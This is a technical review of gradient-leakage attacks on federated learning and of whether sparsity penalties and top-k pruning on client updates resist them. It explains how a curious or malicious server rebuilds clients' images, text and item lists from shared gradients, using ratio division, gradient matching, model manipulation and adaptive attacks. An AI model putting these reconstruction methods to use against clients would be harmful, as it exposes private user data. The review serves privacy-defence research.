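# Regularisation-based defences against gradient leakage in federated learning, and how they fare against stronger reconstruction attacks

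## What does a client send in federated learning, and how can its data be rebuilt from it?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or institutions who hold it. Each participant, or client, computes an update from its own data and sends only that to a central server. The update is either a gradient (a list of corrections to the model) or the change in the model's weights after some local training. Google trains its phone keyboard this way, and hospitals have used it to train on patient records that they cannot pool. The method protects privacy only to the extent that the update reveals little about the data, and it often reveals a lot. Since the late 2010s, researchers have built reconstruction attacks, also known as gradient inversion or gradient leakage, which rebuild a client's photographs or sentences from its update.

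Some defences try to reduce the number of non-zero entries in the update before it leaves the client. The client adds a penalty to its computation, typically an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the entries' absolute values and pushes small entries to exactly zero. An update with fewer non-zero entries is meant to carry less information about the data. Few experiments test such a penalty directly. Most test a related method, top-k pruning, which keeps the k largest entries of the update unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Judging either method requires some understanding of what an undefended update contains and how attackers rebuild data from it.

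### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named federated learning and set out its basic procedure in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. In each training round, the server sends the current model, a list of weights wₜ, to a random fraction of the clients. Each chosen client k runs the model on its own nₖ examples, computes an update and sends it back. The server then averages the updates, weighting each by the client's share of the data, to get the model for the next round.

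In the simplest version, FedSGD (federated stochastic gradient descent), a client computes one gradient per round. The gradient gₖ has one number for every weight in the model, and that number is the rate at which the client's average error would change if the weight moved a little. With n for the number of examples the clients hold between them and η for the learning rate, the server's step is

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η Σₖ (nₖ/n) gₖ

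FedSGD takes many rounds, and phones have slow uplinks, so FedAvg (federated averaging) has each client do more work between messages. A client with nₖ examples makes E passes over its data in batches of B, updating its copy of the model after each batch, so it takes E·nₖ/B steps before it reports. With 600 examples, batches of 10 and five passes, it takes 300 steps and sends back only the end result. McMahan and colleagues found that this cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with FedSGD. With a single pass and all the data in one batch, FedAvg reduces to FedSGD.

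Under FedSGD, the server has an exact gradient, computed at weights it knows. Under FedAvg, it can subtract the model it sent out from the model it got back, but Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *SoK* that the difference is the accumulated change over many steps. The server never sees the intermediate weights.

McMahan and colleagues expected updates to be fairly safe. They argued that an update can never contain more information than the data it comes from, and will generally contain much less. They noted an exception in a footnote. If the model's input is a list of which words occur in a text, the non-zero entries of the gradient identify exactly the words the user has typed. They thought a dense network, such as an image classifier, would be harder to attack, though attacks were still possible.

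### A ratio that returns the input

A year later, Phong, Aono and colleagues warned in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption* (2017) that shared updates can leak local data to a server that only inspects them. The simplest such leak can be shown in two lines of algebra.

Take a fully connected layer, in which every output depends on every input. Output i is zᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ + bᵢ, where x is the input, W the weights and b the biases. Write L for the loss (the model's error on the example) and δᵢ for the derivative of L with respect to zᵢ, which one can think of as the error at neuron i. For a single example the chain rule gives

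∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = δᵢ · xⱼ  and  ∂L/∂bᵢ = δᵢ

The update contains the gradients for a neuron's weights and its bias, and dividing the gradient for weight j by the bias gradient gives the input xⱼ. Suppose three pixels have the values 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 and the error at some neuron is −0.5. The client sends −0.10, −0.45 and −0.20 for that neuron's weights and −0.5 for its bias, and dividing each of the first three numbers by −0.5 recovers the pixels exactly. The attacker needs no search and no assumption about what photographs look like, and one neuron with a non-zero error is enough. Scaling the whole update does not protect the client, because the factor cancels in the division.

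Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) proved in *Inverting Gradients* that the same method works through a stack of fully connected layers. The attacker starts at a layer with a bias and uses the derivative found there to recover the input to the layer before it, and so on back to the network's input. The proof requires only that the loss has a non-zero derivative with respect to at least one output of each layer.

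Most image classifiers begin with convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture, and have a fully connected layer only at the end. There the division returns the input to the last layer, which is a compressed description of the image, so this method does not recover the image itself. *iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) showed that the true label can always be recovered from a gradient when the classifier trains on the usual cross-entropy loss. The error at the output for class i is the predicted probability pᵢ if i is a wrong class, and pᵢ − 1 if it is the right one. Only the right class has a negative error, so the sign of the error identifies it. Many later attacks treat labels as known.

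All of this assumes a gradient computed from one example, but a client normally averages its gradient over a batch. The ratio for neuron i then becomes a blend of all the inputs in the batch, each weighted by its own error at that neuron, and the blend is usually unrecognisable. However, many networks use the ReLU activation, which passes positive values on and replaces negative ones with zero, and an example that a neuron zeroes out contributes nothing to that neuron's gradient. The ratio therefore equals an example's input if no other example in the batch activates the neuron, which is the condition *ARES* (2026) gives for exact recovery. The share of images that can be recovered this way is the share that are alone in activating some neuron, and it shrinks as the batch grows.

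Until recently this looked like a fairly hard limit. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) reports that earlier single-round attacks recovered only about half of a batch of 100, even with full control over the network's parameters. Its own attack borrows a decoding method called peeling from erasure-correcting codes, which restore lost pieces of a message. The decoder solves for one piece, subtracts it from everything it was mixed into, and repeats with whichever piece that exposes. Applied to gradients, this recovers 94 to 100 per cent of batches of up to 128 photographs from ImageNet, a large standard collection, when the attacker only observes an honestly trained network. An attacker who can also alter the model recovers more than 90 per cent at batch sizes of several hundred. These results supersede the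 2024 statement by Du and colleagues that an honest server using analytic methods can recover only a single image on a shallow model. However, they concern one FedSGD gradient with neither a penalty nor pruning applied, so they leave the FedAvg case open.

### Gradient matching

*Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) introduced the other main method, which uses a search instead of algebra. It works on networks where the ratio does not recover the input. The attacker has the client's gradient g and the same model the client used, and proceeds as follows.

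1. Fill an image x′ with random noise and pick a random label y′.
2. Run the pair through the model and compute its gradient g′, just as the client would have.
3. Measure the distance between the two gradients, D = ‖g′ − g‖², the sum of the squared differences over all entries.
4. Work out how D changes with each pixel of x′ and each entry of y′, and shift them all a little in the direction that lowers D.
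5. Go back to step 2 and repeat, typically for hundreds of iterations, until D stops falling.

The search adjusts the data x′ while holding the weights fixed, the reverse of ordinary training. If it succeeds, x′ ends up close to the client's image, because few other images would produce the same gradient.

Step 4 takes the derivative of a gradient, so the network has to be smooth. Zhu and colleagues replaced the ReLU activations of their ResNet-56, a deep image classifier, with smooth sigmoid ones and removed its strides (the steps by which filters skip pixels). They also attacked networks with random weights, before any training. Under those conditions the attack returned near copies of handwritten digits, house numbers, small photographs and faces. Its average squared pixel error was below 0.03, while that of an earlier method based on a generative model stayed above 0.2. For text, they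 attacked BERT, a language model, by matching gradients in the space of word embeddings (the vectors that represent words) and then looking up the nearest word to each vector. After 30 iterations the attack had recovered most of a sentence from a conference web page.

Batches make this method less effective, but for different reasons than with the ratio. The gradient of a batch does not depend on the order of its images, so N images have N! equally good arrangements, and the search gets pulled between them. Zhu and colleagues got round this by updating one image at a time, but their attack still worked only up to batches of 8 and images of 64 × 64 pixels. A larger batch also adds unknowns, while the number of gradient entries stays the same.

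Almost all later matching attacks fit one template, which Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, write as a matching term plus a prior term:

reconstruction = the x′ that minimises Dist(g′, g) + α · R(x′)

Dist is some distance between gradients. R is the prior, a score for how implausible x′ is as a piece of data, and α sets how much the prior counts. Deep Leakage from Gradients has the squared distance and no prior. Geiping and colleagues changed both parts. For the distance they took the cosine distance,

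1 − ⟨g′, g⟩ / (‖g′‖ · ‖g‖)

which compares only the directions of the two gradients and ignores their lengths. Their argument was that the length mostly reflects how far training has got, since a well-trained model makes small errors and so has small gradients, while the direction carries the information about the particular image. For the prior they took total variation, the summed difference between neighbouring pixels. Random speckle scores high and a photograph, with its smooth patches, scores low. Du and colleagues class this kind of prior among the things any server can easily have. Others require much more, such as a generative model trained on data like the client's.

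To attack FedAvg, the attacker simulates the client's local training on the guessed images, step by step, and compares the total change in the weights with the change the client reported. The attacker has to know or guess how many steps the client took and at what learning rate.

### Who the attacker is

The natural attacker is whoever runs the server, and the literature classifies attackers by what they are willing to do. An honest-but-curious server follows the training protocol and only analyses what it receives, so clients see nothing unusual. Geiping and colleagues allow this attacker to store and process each client's update separately, but not to redesign the model to suit the attack or send out weights other than those of the real global model. Most published attacks assume this kind of server.

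Attackers who keep to that rule can still differ a good deal in what they know. Du and colleagues rank the assumptions, starting with what every server has (the update, the model, and the number and size of the images) and then easy priors such as smoothness. Stronger assumptions include knowing the distribution of the client's data, the client's local training settings, and the batch-normalisation statistics, which are averages that some networks compute over each batch and that a client need not share. Huang and colleagues found that the 2020 attack by Geiping and colleagues tacitly relied on those statistics and on known labels, and that it weakened considerably without them. This finding is part of a wider dispute about how well such attacks work in practice.

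A malicious server also alters the model it sends out so that the updates reveal more. *Dealing Doubt* (Shi, Kotevska and colleagues, 2024) surveys these attacks, most of which make the ratio recover individual images from a large batch. In Fowl and others' design, the server places a big fully connected layer at the front of the network and sets its weights so that each neuron responds only to images above a certain brightness, with the threshold rising from neuron to neuron. Subtracting the gradients of two neighbouring neurons cancels the contribution of every image brighter than both thresholds, leaving only that of images between them. If there is only one such image, dividing by the difference between the neurons' bias gradients recovers it. Such attacks can also get around secure aggregation, a protocol that shows the server only the sum of many clients' updates.

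Du and colleagues think researchers assume malicious servers too readily, since a client could easily spot the strange model such a server would send. Geiping and colleagues are less sure, and describe a simpler manipulation that swaps two rows in the final layer so that the model effectively confuses two labels. This makes the gradients larger and the reconstructions better, and they judged it hard for a user to detect as long as the gradients stay within their usual size. Who is right depends on whether anyone checks the models that clients receive. On a phone, the software or a provider the user trusts would have to do this.

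An adaptive attacker knows which defence the client uses and builds it into the attack, which matters most for penalties and pruning. The attacker need not be malicious. *SVDefense* (Luo, Yau and Song, 2025) treats an honest-but-curious server as adaptive by default, arguing that a defence's settings are fixed and a determined adversary can find them out. With pruning there is little to find out, because the zeros are visible in the update. The attacker sets the same entries of g′ to zero in step 2 and carries on as before.

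### How close a reconstruction is

Papers on these attacks score a reconstruction against the original image, usually with one or more of four measures. The mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared difference over all pixels. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the MSE on a logarithmic scale in decibels. For pixel values between 0 and 1, it is 10 · log₁₀(1/MSE), so a higher PSNR means a closer match.

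A PSNR of 12 dB is very poor, corresponding to a typical pixel error of about a quarter of the range from black to white. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 colour photographs, a flat image in the dataset's average colour scores about 12 dB, even though it contains no information about the particular picture. Around 20 dB, the typical error is a tenth of the range, and a picture is often recognisable but degraded. Lossy image compression normally gives between 30 and 50 dB. At 36 dB, the typical error is about 1.6 per cent of the range, or four steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and most people would take the reconstruction and the original for the same image.

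One experiment by Luo and colleagues produced results at both ends of that scale. They pruned 90 per cent of the entries from updates computed on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and ran the attack of Geiping and colleagues, which reached 12.9 dB. When they made the attack adaptive, in the way just described, it reached 36.1 dB against the same pruning. The defence did not include an L1 penalty.

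PSNR compares images pixel by pixel, which can mislead. A reconstruction that shows a face perfectly but shifted a few pixels to the left scores badly, even though it exposes the person. The structural similarity index (SSIM) partly fixes this by comparing brightness, contrast and structure within small windows; identical images score 1. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares a neural network's internal responses to the two images, and a lower score means they are more alike. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), which introduced LPIPS, reports that such features match human judgements of similarity far better than PSNR or SSIM do. In the pruning experiment by Luo and colleagues, LPIPS fell from 0.50 to 0.02 when the attack became adaptive, so LPIPS and PSNR agree in that case.

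A higher PSNR does not always mean a better-looking reconstruction. Geiping and colleagues measured 19.8 dB on an untrained ResNet and 14.0 dB on a trained one, yet found that the reconstructions from the trained network looked better. An average score over a batch can also hide leaks of individual images. When the same group attacked a gradient averaged over 100 small images, most of the reconstructions were unrecognisable, but a handful were clear enough to identify the object. Shi and colleagues note that researchers generally count an attack as a success if it recovers at least one image from the batch.

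### What the first attacks achieved

*Inverting Gradients* compares its attack with the older squared-distance method. On the small, smooth, untrained network that Zhu and colleagues had used, the older method was much better, at 46 dB against 18 dB. On a trained ResNet, which is closer to anything in use, it reached only 6.9 dB, while the new attack reached 14.0 dB. Geiping and colleagues also tested which parts of their attack mattered, using a trained ResNet-18 and ten CIFAR-10 images. The full attack scored 20.1 dB. Going back to the squared distance lowered the score by 5 dB, and replacing the Adam optimiser with the one from 2019 lowered it by 15 dB. Dropping the total variation prior lowered it by 0.2 dB. An intact gradient seems to determine a small image almost by itself, and the prior would probably matter more once a defence has removed part of the update.

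The attack was also the first to recover recognisable full-size photographs from the gradients of a trained 152-layer network. How much it recovered depended on the picture. It revealed much of two photographs of tench, a freshwater fish, but almost nothing of one of a black swan.

For FedAvg, Geiping and colleagues attacked a small untrained convolutional network and varied the client's local training. The client sent raw updates, with no penalty or pruning.

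| Client's data and local training | Mean PSNR |
|---|---|
| 1 image, 5 passes | 25.1 dB |
| 4 images in batches of 2, 1 pass | 16.9 dB |
| 8 images in batches of 2, 1 pass | 14.7 dB |
| 8 images in one batch, 1 pass | 16.5 dB |
| 8 images in one batch, 5 passes | 16.6 dB |

The number of images affected the reconstruction far more than the number of passes. With a single image, even 100 local steps did not visibly degrade the reconstruction, and the only failure came at a learning rate so high that training itself would have diverged. However, these are small cases, and the attacker knew how many steps the client had taken, so the results may not hold for a phone with several hundred examples and unknown settings.

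The field began with these two attacks, but much stronger ones now exist. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) reviews later work that extended attacks to large batches, to leakage that builds up over several rounds of training, and to text. Other attacks replace the simple smoothness prior with generative models or trained inverters. Many defences were first tested against the attacks of 2019 and 2020, and a defence that stops those may not stop later ones. Huang and colleagues raised this concern about pruning in 2021. Zhu and colleagues had used their own attack to work out how much of an update to prune, and the same amount might not be safe against a stronger attack.

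## How is a sparsity penalty on the update supposed to hide the data?

Zhu and colleagues pruned a finished update, whereas a sparsity penalty acts earlier, during local training. The client adds a term to its training loss that penalises changes to the weights, so a weight changes only if the change lowers the error by enough to outweigh the penalty. Many weights then do not change, and their entries in the update are zero.

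### L1, L2 and L0 penalties

The update Δ has one entry Δᵢ for each weight. The client adds a penalty to its loss, equal to some measure of the size of Δ multiplied by the penalty strength λ. The usual measures behave quite differently from one another near zero.

The L2 penalty is the sum of the squared entries. It pulls each entry towards zero in proportion to the entry's size, so it pulls an entry of 0.001 a thousandth as hard as an entry of 1. It therefore shrinks the entries without making any of them exactly zero.

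The L1 penalty sums the absolute values of the update's entries and pulls each nonzero entry toward zero with the same strength, λ, whatever its size. If moving a weight lowers the loss by less than λ per unit of movement, the weight stays where it was.

The L0 penalty counts the non-zero entries in the update. A tiny change adds as much to the penalty as a huge one, so the penalty does not shrink the entries that remain non-zero. It is the most direct way to encourage sparsity, but a count has no useful derivative, and minimising it exactly over a whole network means searching through combinations of weights, so the L1 penalty is the usual substitute.

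Statisticians have used L1 penalties since the 1990s in a regression method called the lasso. Kim, Woo and colleagues (2022), in *Communication-Efficient and Drift-Robust Federated Learning via Elastic Net*, note that the lasso tends to keep only one variable, more or less arbitrarily, from a group of strongly correlated ones. The elastic net adds an L2 penalty so that it keeps or drops such variables together.

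### One training step with an L1 penalty

An ordinary gradient step is itself the answer to a small minimisation problem. With gradient g and step size η, the client chooses the Δ that minimises

g·Δ + ‖Δ‖²/(2η)

The first term estimates how much the loss changes if the weights move by Δ. The second keeps the step short, because that estimate only holds nearby. Setting the derivative g + Δ/η to zero gives the familiar Δ = −ηg. With an L1 penalty the client minimises this instead:

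g·Δ + ‖Δ‖²/(2η) + λ‖Δ‖₁

Each term is a sum over entries, so one can solve for each entry separately. Suppose Δᵢ is positive. The derivative is then gᵢ + Δᵢ/η + λ, and setting it to zero gives Δᵢ = −η(gᵢ + λ), which is positive only if gᵢ is below −λ. If Δᵢ is negative, the same steps give Δᵢ = −η(gᵢ − λ), which requires gᵢ to be above λ. For any gᵢ between −λ and λ neither case works, and the minimum is at Δᵢ = 0. Together,

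Δ = −η · S(g), where S(gᵢ) = sign(gᵢ) · max(|gᵢ| − λ, 0)

S is soft thresholding, which sets gradient entries with magnitude below λ to zero and moves the rest towards zero by λ. It is a standard step in algorithms for the lasso, including the differentially private one in *From Noisy Fixed-Point Iterations to Private ADMM for Centralized and Federated Learning* (2023).

The same derivation with an L2 penalty, (μ/2)‖Δ‖², gives Δ = −ηg/(1 + ημ), which is the ordinary step divided by a constant. With an L0 penalty, setting an entry to its ordinary value −ηgᵢ instead of zero lowers the rest of the objective by ηgᵢ²/2 but adds λ to the penalty, so the client sends −ηgᵢ if |gᵢ| exceeds √(2λ/η) and zero otherwise.

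The three-pixel neuron from the earlier example shows the difference. The table leaves out the common factor −η, which cancels when the attacker divides by the bias gradient. The L2 penalty halves the step, λ is 0.15, and pruning keeps three of the four entries.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Bias | Pixels the division returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | −0.10 | −0.45 | −0.20 | −0.50 | 0.20, 0.90, 0.40 |
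| L2 penalty | −0.05 | −0.225 | −0.10 | −0.25 | 0.20, 0.90, 0.40 |
| L1 penalty | 0 | −0.30 | −0.05 | −0.35 | 0, 0.86, 0.14 |
| Top-k pruning, k = 3 | 0 | −0.45 | −0.20 | −0.50 | 0, 0.90, 0.40 |

Over a single step, the L2 penalty gives no protection against this attack or against gradient matching with the cosine distance, which ignores the gradient's length. The L1 penalty and pruning both hide the darkest pixel. The L1 penalty also distorts the other two pixels, which pruning leaves exact, so it protects more than pruning as long as the attacker doesn't know λ. An attacker who knows λ can add 0.15 back to the size of each nonzero entry in the L1 row and get the pruning row.

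Under this formula, whether an entry vanishes depends only on how |gᵢ| compares with λ. Gradients shrink as training goes on, so a client that keeps λ fixed sends its densest updates in the first rounds. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2023) chose those rounds for their attacks in *Securing Distributed SGD against Gradient Leakage Threats*.

### Top-k pruning

Pruning skips the penalty and keeps the k largest entries of the finished gradient by absolute value. If λ lies between the k-th and (k+1)-th largest absolute values, soft thresholding produces the same mask (the record of which entries are zero) as top-k pruning, but shrinks each surviving entry by λ. In practice, a client that prunes chooses in advance how many entries to send, while a client that uses a penalty chooses λ, so the number of entries varies between clients and rounds.

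How much a client has to prune depends on the data. Wei and colleagues report that pruning by size began to protect only once it removed more than 40 per cent of the entries for MNIST digits, 50 per cent for CIFAR-10 and 80 per cent for LFW, a collection of face photographs. The attacks did not allow for the pruning, so these figures are best read as minimums. Wei and colleagues also found that sending a random subset of the entries above some threshold was at best equal to pruning by size, for both accuracy and protection.

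Researchers disagree about which entries to remove. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) describes the usual choice of deleting the small ones. *Evaluating Selective Encryption Against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2025) cites a 2023 defence that deletes the large ones instead, and notes that it was supported by evidence of effectiveness but not by theory. An L1 penalty cannot delete the large entries because it keeps them.

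### Penalties on weights, activations and updates

Papers often speak of "L1 regularisation" without making clear what it acts on, and a penalty on one quantity need not make another sparse.

Sparsity penalties are traditionally applied to the model's weights. Li, Long and Zhou (2023), in *Federated Recommendation with Additive Personalization*, put an L1 penalty on a table of item descriptions that all clients share, and say that sending a sparse table reduces both the amount of data sent and the privacy risk. But they also show that if a client takes part in two consecutive rounds, the server can subtract one table from the next and obtain the client's gradient. They acknowledge that user data can still be extracted, and add clipping and noise for differential privacy. Any sparsity penalty on weights has this weakness, because a weight that stays at zero contributes a zero to the update,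 but every other weight changes by its usual amount, however small.

Other work on sparse weights has different goals. *An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Federated Learning* (2021) introduces *FedSparse* to reduce communication, and compares it with a version of FedAvg in which clients use a group L1 penalty, which removes weights in whole blocks. In *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning*, Li, Rakin and colleagues (2023) use an L1 penalty on the clients' part of a divided model to make it harder for a malicious client to steal the rest, rather than to protect the data. *Deep Leakage from Model in Federated Learning* (2022) does test reconstruction, but it deletes entries from the transmitted weights instead of using a penalty. It found that deleting more than half of them could be enough to protect the data on a small fully connected network.

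A penalty can also act on activations, the values that pass from one layer to the next. Each activation is a factor in the gradient of every weight it feeds, so a zero activation makes a whole column of the update zero. Soteria, the defence in *Provable Defense against Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning from Representation Perspective* (2020), is similar, though it uses no L1 penalty. It alters the compressed description of the image that enters the last layer, and the client computes its update from the altered version.

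The remaining option is to penalise the update itself. FedElasticNet, the method of Kim and colleagues, does this. Starting from the server's model θ₀, client k looks for the weights θ that minimise

Lₖ(θ) + (λ₂/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² + λ₁‖θ − θ₀‖₁

where Lₖ is its ordinary loss, and sends the difference θ − θ₀. The L2 term keeps clients with unusual data from drifting too far from the shared model. The L1 term makes the difference sparse, and its purpose is cheaper communication. Kim and colleagues do not test privacy.

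In Kim and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, with data spread evenly among the clients, each update had roughly 820,000 entries. The penalties removed 24 per cent of them when added to a simple training method called FedProx, and 79 per cent when added to a more elaborate one, FedDyn. The FedDyn updates still had about 170,000 entries left, compared with the 3,072 pixel values in one CIFAR-10 image. Kim and colleagues chose λ₁ to be as large as possible without hurting accuracy, not to stop an attack.

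Most of those zeros probably came from a separate cut-off, which is a form of pruning, rather than from the L1 penalty. The result Δ = −η · S(g) holds for one exactly solved step. Over many steps of ordinary training, the penalty only adds a push of ηλ towards zero each time, and an entry close to zero tends to jump back and forth across it. Kim and colleagues therefore also set every entry below a cut-off ε to zero before sending. In the FedProx version, λ₁ was 10⁻⁶ and ε, on CIFAR-10, was 10⁻³. Even with a step size of 1, the penalty would need 1,000 steps to move an entry by as much as the cut-off.

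### The case for a sparse update

The basic argument is that deleting entries from the update leaves fewer constraints on the image, so more images should fit what remains. A matching attack uses every entry as a constraint on its guessed image, and the division attack needs particular entries to recover particular pixels.

*A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* proves a related theorem. Suppose that moving an input by some distance changes its gradient by at most l times that distance. If the client sends g′ instead of its gradient g, then any input whose own gradient equals g′ must lie at least ‖g′ − g‖/l away from the real one. This minimum distance grows as the defence moves the update further. In the four-entry example, pruning moves the gradient by 0.10 and soft thresholding moves it by 0.28, so the theorem gives a larger minimum reconstruction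 error for the L1 penalty.

But the halving L2 penalty moves it by 0.35, more than either, and the division still returns all three pixels exactly. The theorem covers only an attacker who looks for an input whose gradient equals the update as received. It does not cover the division, or an attacker who applies the defence to the guessed gradient before comparing it with the update.

A second argument is that deleting the small entries of a gradient removes private information while keeping what the model needs. This assumes that the fine detail of a particular image sits mainly in the small entries, and that the large ones carry the broad features. Most entries are small, and there is better evidence that training can do without many of them than that deleting them protects privacy. A small entry can come from a dim pixel, but it can also come from a bright pixel at a neuron with a small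 error, and that pixel may survive in another neuron's entries. *RecUP-FL* (2023) argues that defences of this sort treat the whole update alike, and so protect some harmless entries too much and some sensitive ones too little.

Defenders also appeal to overfitting, the tendency of a model to memorise its training examples. *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender Systems* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that regularisation can defend against membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a given record was in the training data, because it narrows the gap between how a model treats examples it has seen and ones it has not. This argument is sound for membership inference, but it does not carry over easily to reconstruction, which works on the gradient of a network with random weights that has not yet memorised anything.

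Sparse updates also take less bandwidth to send, and researchers wanted them for that reason before gradient leakage was a concern. Konečný, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Federated Learning*, proposed updates restricted to a random mask or a simple structure, as well as updates that the client compresses after computing them. They reported that such methods reduced the amount of data uploaded by two orders of magnitude. A defence that also saves bandwidth is easier to adopt than one that only adds noise.

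Sparsity can also support differential privacy, which does come with a guarantee. A client typically clips its update, scaling it down to a maximum length S, and then adds noise in proportion to S. If the original update is much longer than S, clipping discards a lot of information. *Differentially Private Federated Learning with Local Regularization and Sparsification* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) adds a penalty on the squared length of the update that applies only when the length exceeds S. It then zeroes the entries whose removal should change the loss least, estimated from the product of each entry and its gradient. The update is therefore already short before clipping. The privacy guarantee still comes entirely from the clipping and the noise, and the penalty, which is of the L2 type, makes them less harmful to the model.

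### A penalty in federated recommenders

The closest thing to a privacy test of a penalty on the update comes from recommender systems, where the attack targets a list of items instead of an image. In a federated recommender, each client is one user. The client keeps a private vector describing the user's tastes and shares a table of vectors describing the items, such as films.

In federated recommender systems, the sparsity pattern itself leaks data. *SecEmb* (2025) points out that the gradient for an item is zero unless the user has interacted with it, so the mask is effectively a list of what the user has watched or bought. Training usually obscures this list, because the client also includes "negative" items that the user has not touched. In *Interaction-level Membership Inference Attack Against Federated Recommender Systems*, Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2023) used four negatives for each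 real item and tested whether an honest-but-curious server could tell the two kinds apart.

In Yuan and colleagues' attack, the server guesses at random which items are real, trains its own copy of the recommender on that guess, and compares the resulting item vectors with the ones the client sent. It accepts the best-matching fifth of the items as correct guesses, fixes them, and repeats. The attack's F1 score, which combines the share of named items that are real with the share of real items that are named, was between 0.39 and 0.67, compared with about 0.20 for random guessing.

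Yuan and colleagues' defence adds μ‖Vᵢ − V‖ to the client's loss, where V is the item table the client received, Vᵢ is the one it sends back and μ is the penalty strength. The penalty is meant to limit changes to the shared table, so that the private vector has to learn the user's tastes instead. Yuan and colleagues do not say which norm they use, and nothing in the paper suggests that it is L1. With the Euclidean norm, the penalty would shrink the whole difference together without setting individual entries to zero. The results table covers training without the penalty and at the strongest setting, μ = 1. The hit rate is the share of cases in which the item the user chose appears among the top ten recommendations.

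| Recommender and data | Attack F1, before → after | Hit rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Fed-NCF, films | 0.59 → 0.21 | 0.369 → 0.353 |
| Fed-NCF, games | 0.67 → 0.21 | 0.665 → 0.596 |
| Fed-NCF, phone products | 0.65 → 0.32 | 0.218 → 0.212 |
| Fed-LightGCN, films | 0.39 → 0.17 | 0.407 → 0.387 |
| Fed-LightGCN, games | 0.60 → 0.22 | 0.694 → 0.547 |
| Fed-LightGCN, phone products | 0.43 → 0.33 | 0.180 → 0.162 |

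Yuan and colleagues write that the defence reduced the attack to random guessing in all cases. Four of the six rows support that. On the phone products the attack stayed well above chance, and for Fed-LightGCN a weaker penalty of μ = 0.1 worked better (0.23) than the strongest one. The penalty still compares well with adding noise. For Fed-NCF on films, enough noise to bring the attack down to 0.25 also cut the hit rate from 0.369 to 0.170. The penalty's advantage nearly disappears for Fed-LightGCN on games.

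The attacker in these experiments did not adapt to the defence. A server that knew μ could train its own copy of the recommender with the same penalty, which would make its item vectors comparable with the client's again. Yuan and colleagues report no such test, but they do show that knowing which items are popular usually helps the attacker against an undefended client.

### Why results on pruning have to stand in

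FedElasticNet appears to be the only published method that puts an explicit L1 penalty on the update, and its designers did not test it against an attack. The recommender defence also penalises the update and was tested against an attack, but its norm is probably not L1 and the attack does not reconstruct anything. The review of defences in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, from November 2026, covers pruning, compression, masking, noise and encryption, but not L1 penalties. No one seems to have published an attempt to reconstruct images after training with an L1 penalty on the update.

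When a client sends the result of a single step, results on pruning are a close substitute for results on an L1 penalty. With a suitable λ, both methods keep the same entries, and the penalty preserves those entries' signs and order of size. The adaptive attack also needs little change, since an attacker could apply soft thresholding where Luo and colleagues applied the pruning rule.

Under FedAvg, the penalty and pruning match less closely. The penalty changes every step of local training, while pruning is applied only at the end, and weights that are still free to move can compensate for those the penalty holds in place. The lasso tends to keep one variable from a correlated group, which suggests that the two methods could keep quite different entries, particularly in the first layer of an image model, where neighbouring pixels are nearly identical. No experiment shows whether this difference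 would help the client or the attacker.

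## How much accuracy does the protection cost?

No one seems to have measured how much an L1 penalty on the update reduces accuracy at a given level of protection. The closest measurement is by Li and colleagues, who used an L1 penalty on the weights, rather than the update, against model theft in split federated learning. They trained the same model at several penalty strengths and recorded both its accuracy and how well an attacker could reconstruct the clients' images. Almost all the other evidence on lost accuracy comes from pruning.

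### An L1 penalty in split learning

In split federated learning, each client holds the first layers of the model and the server holds the rest. The client runs its images through its layers and sends the resulting activations to the server, which finishes the computation and returns the gradient the client needs to train its layers. Li and colleagues split VGG-11, an eleven-layer image classifier, in this way and trained it on CIFAR-10. They applied the L1 penalty to the weights of the client's layers.

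The attacker is an honest-but-curious server with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of its own. It trains a separate network to turn activations back into images, then runs it on the activations that real clients send. This attack, called model inversion, uses no gradients. The network trains on the output of the penalised layers, so the attack adapts to the penalty automatically. The reconstruction error in the table is the mean squared error, and a higher value is safer for the client.

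| Penalty strength λ | Accuracy, 5 layers on server | Reconstruction error | Accuracy, 4 layers on server | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.71% | 0.0114 | 91.45% | 0.0217 |
| 0.00005 | 90.43% | 0.0270 | 90.66% | 0.0274 |
| 0.0001 | 88.37% | 0.0239 | 87.90% | 0.0280 |
| 0.0002 | 85.00% | 0.0145 | 82.96% | 0.0262 |

With five layers on the server, the weakest penalty lowers accuracy by 1.3 points and more than doubles the attacker's error. Stronger penalties lower accuracy further and protect less. The strongest lowers accuracy by 6.7 points and keeps only about a fifth of the protection that the weakest one added. With four layers on the server, strengthening the penalty beyond the weakest setting barely changes the protection but lowers accuracy by another 7.7 points.

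Li and colleagues do not comment on the reversal. It may occur because they chose the penalty to limit how much the client's layers can extract from an image, and layers that change an image little may be easier to invert. Their results fit this guess, since inversion works better when the client has fewer layers, but the table has only four settings and no error bars.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the highest reconstruction error in the five-layer column corresponds to a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 15.7 dB, compared with 19.4 dB without a defence. A flat image in the average colour scores about 12 dB, so even the best-protected client leaks some information about its images. Moving one layer from the server to the client, without any penalty, gives about two thirds of the best penalty's gain in protection and lowers accuracy by 0.3 points. It also gives the client more work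 and leaves one layer fewer for someone stealing the model to copy.

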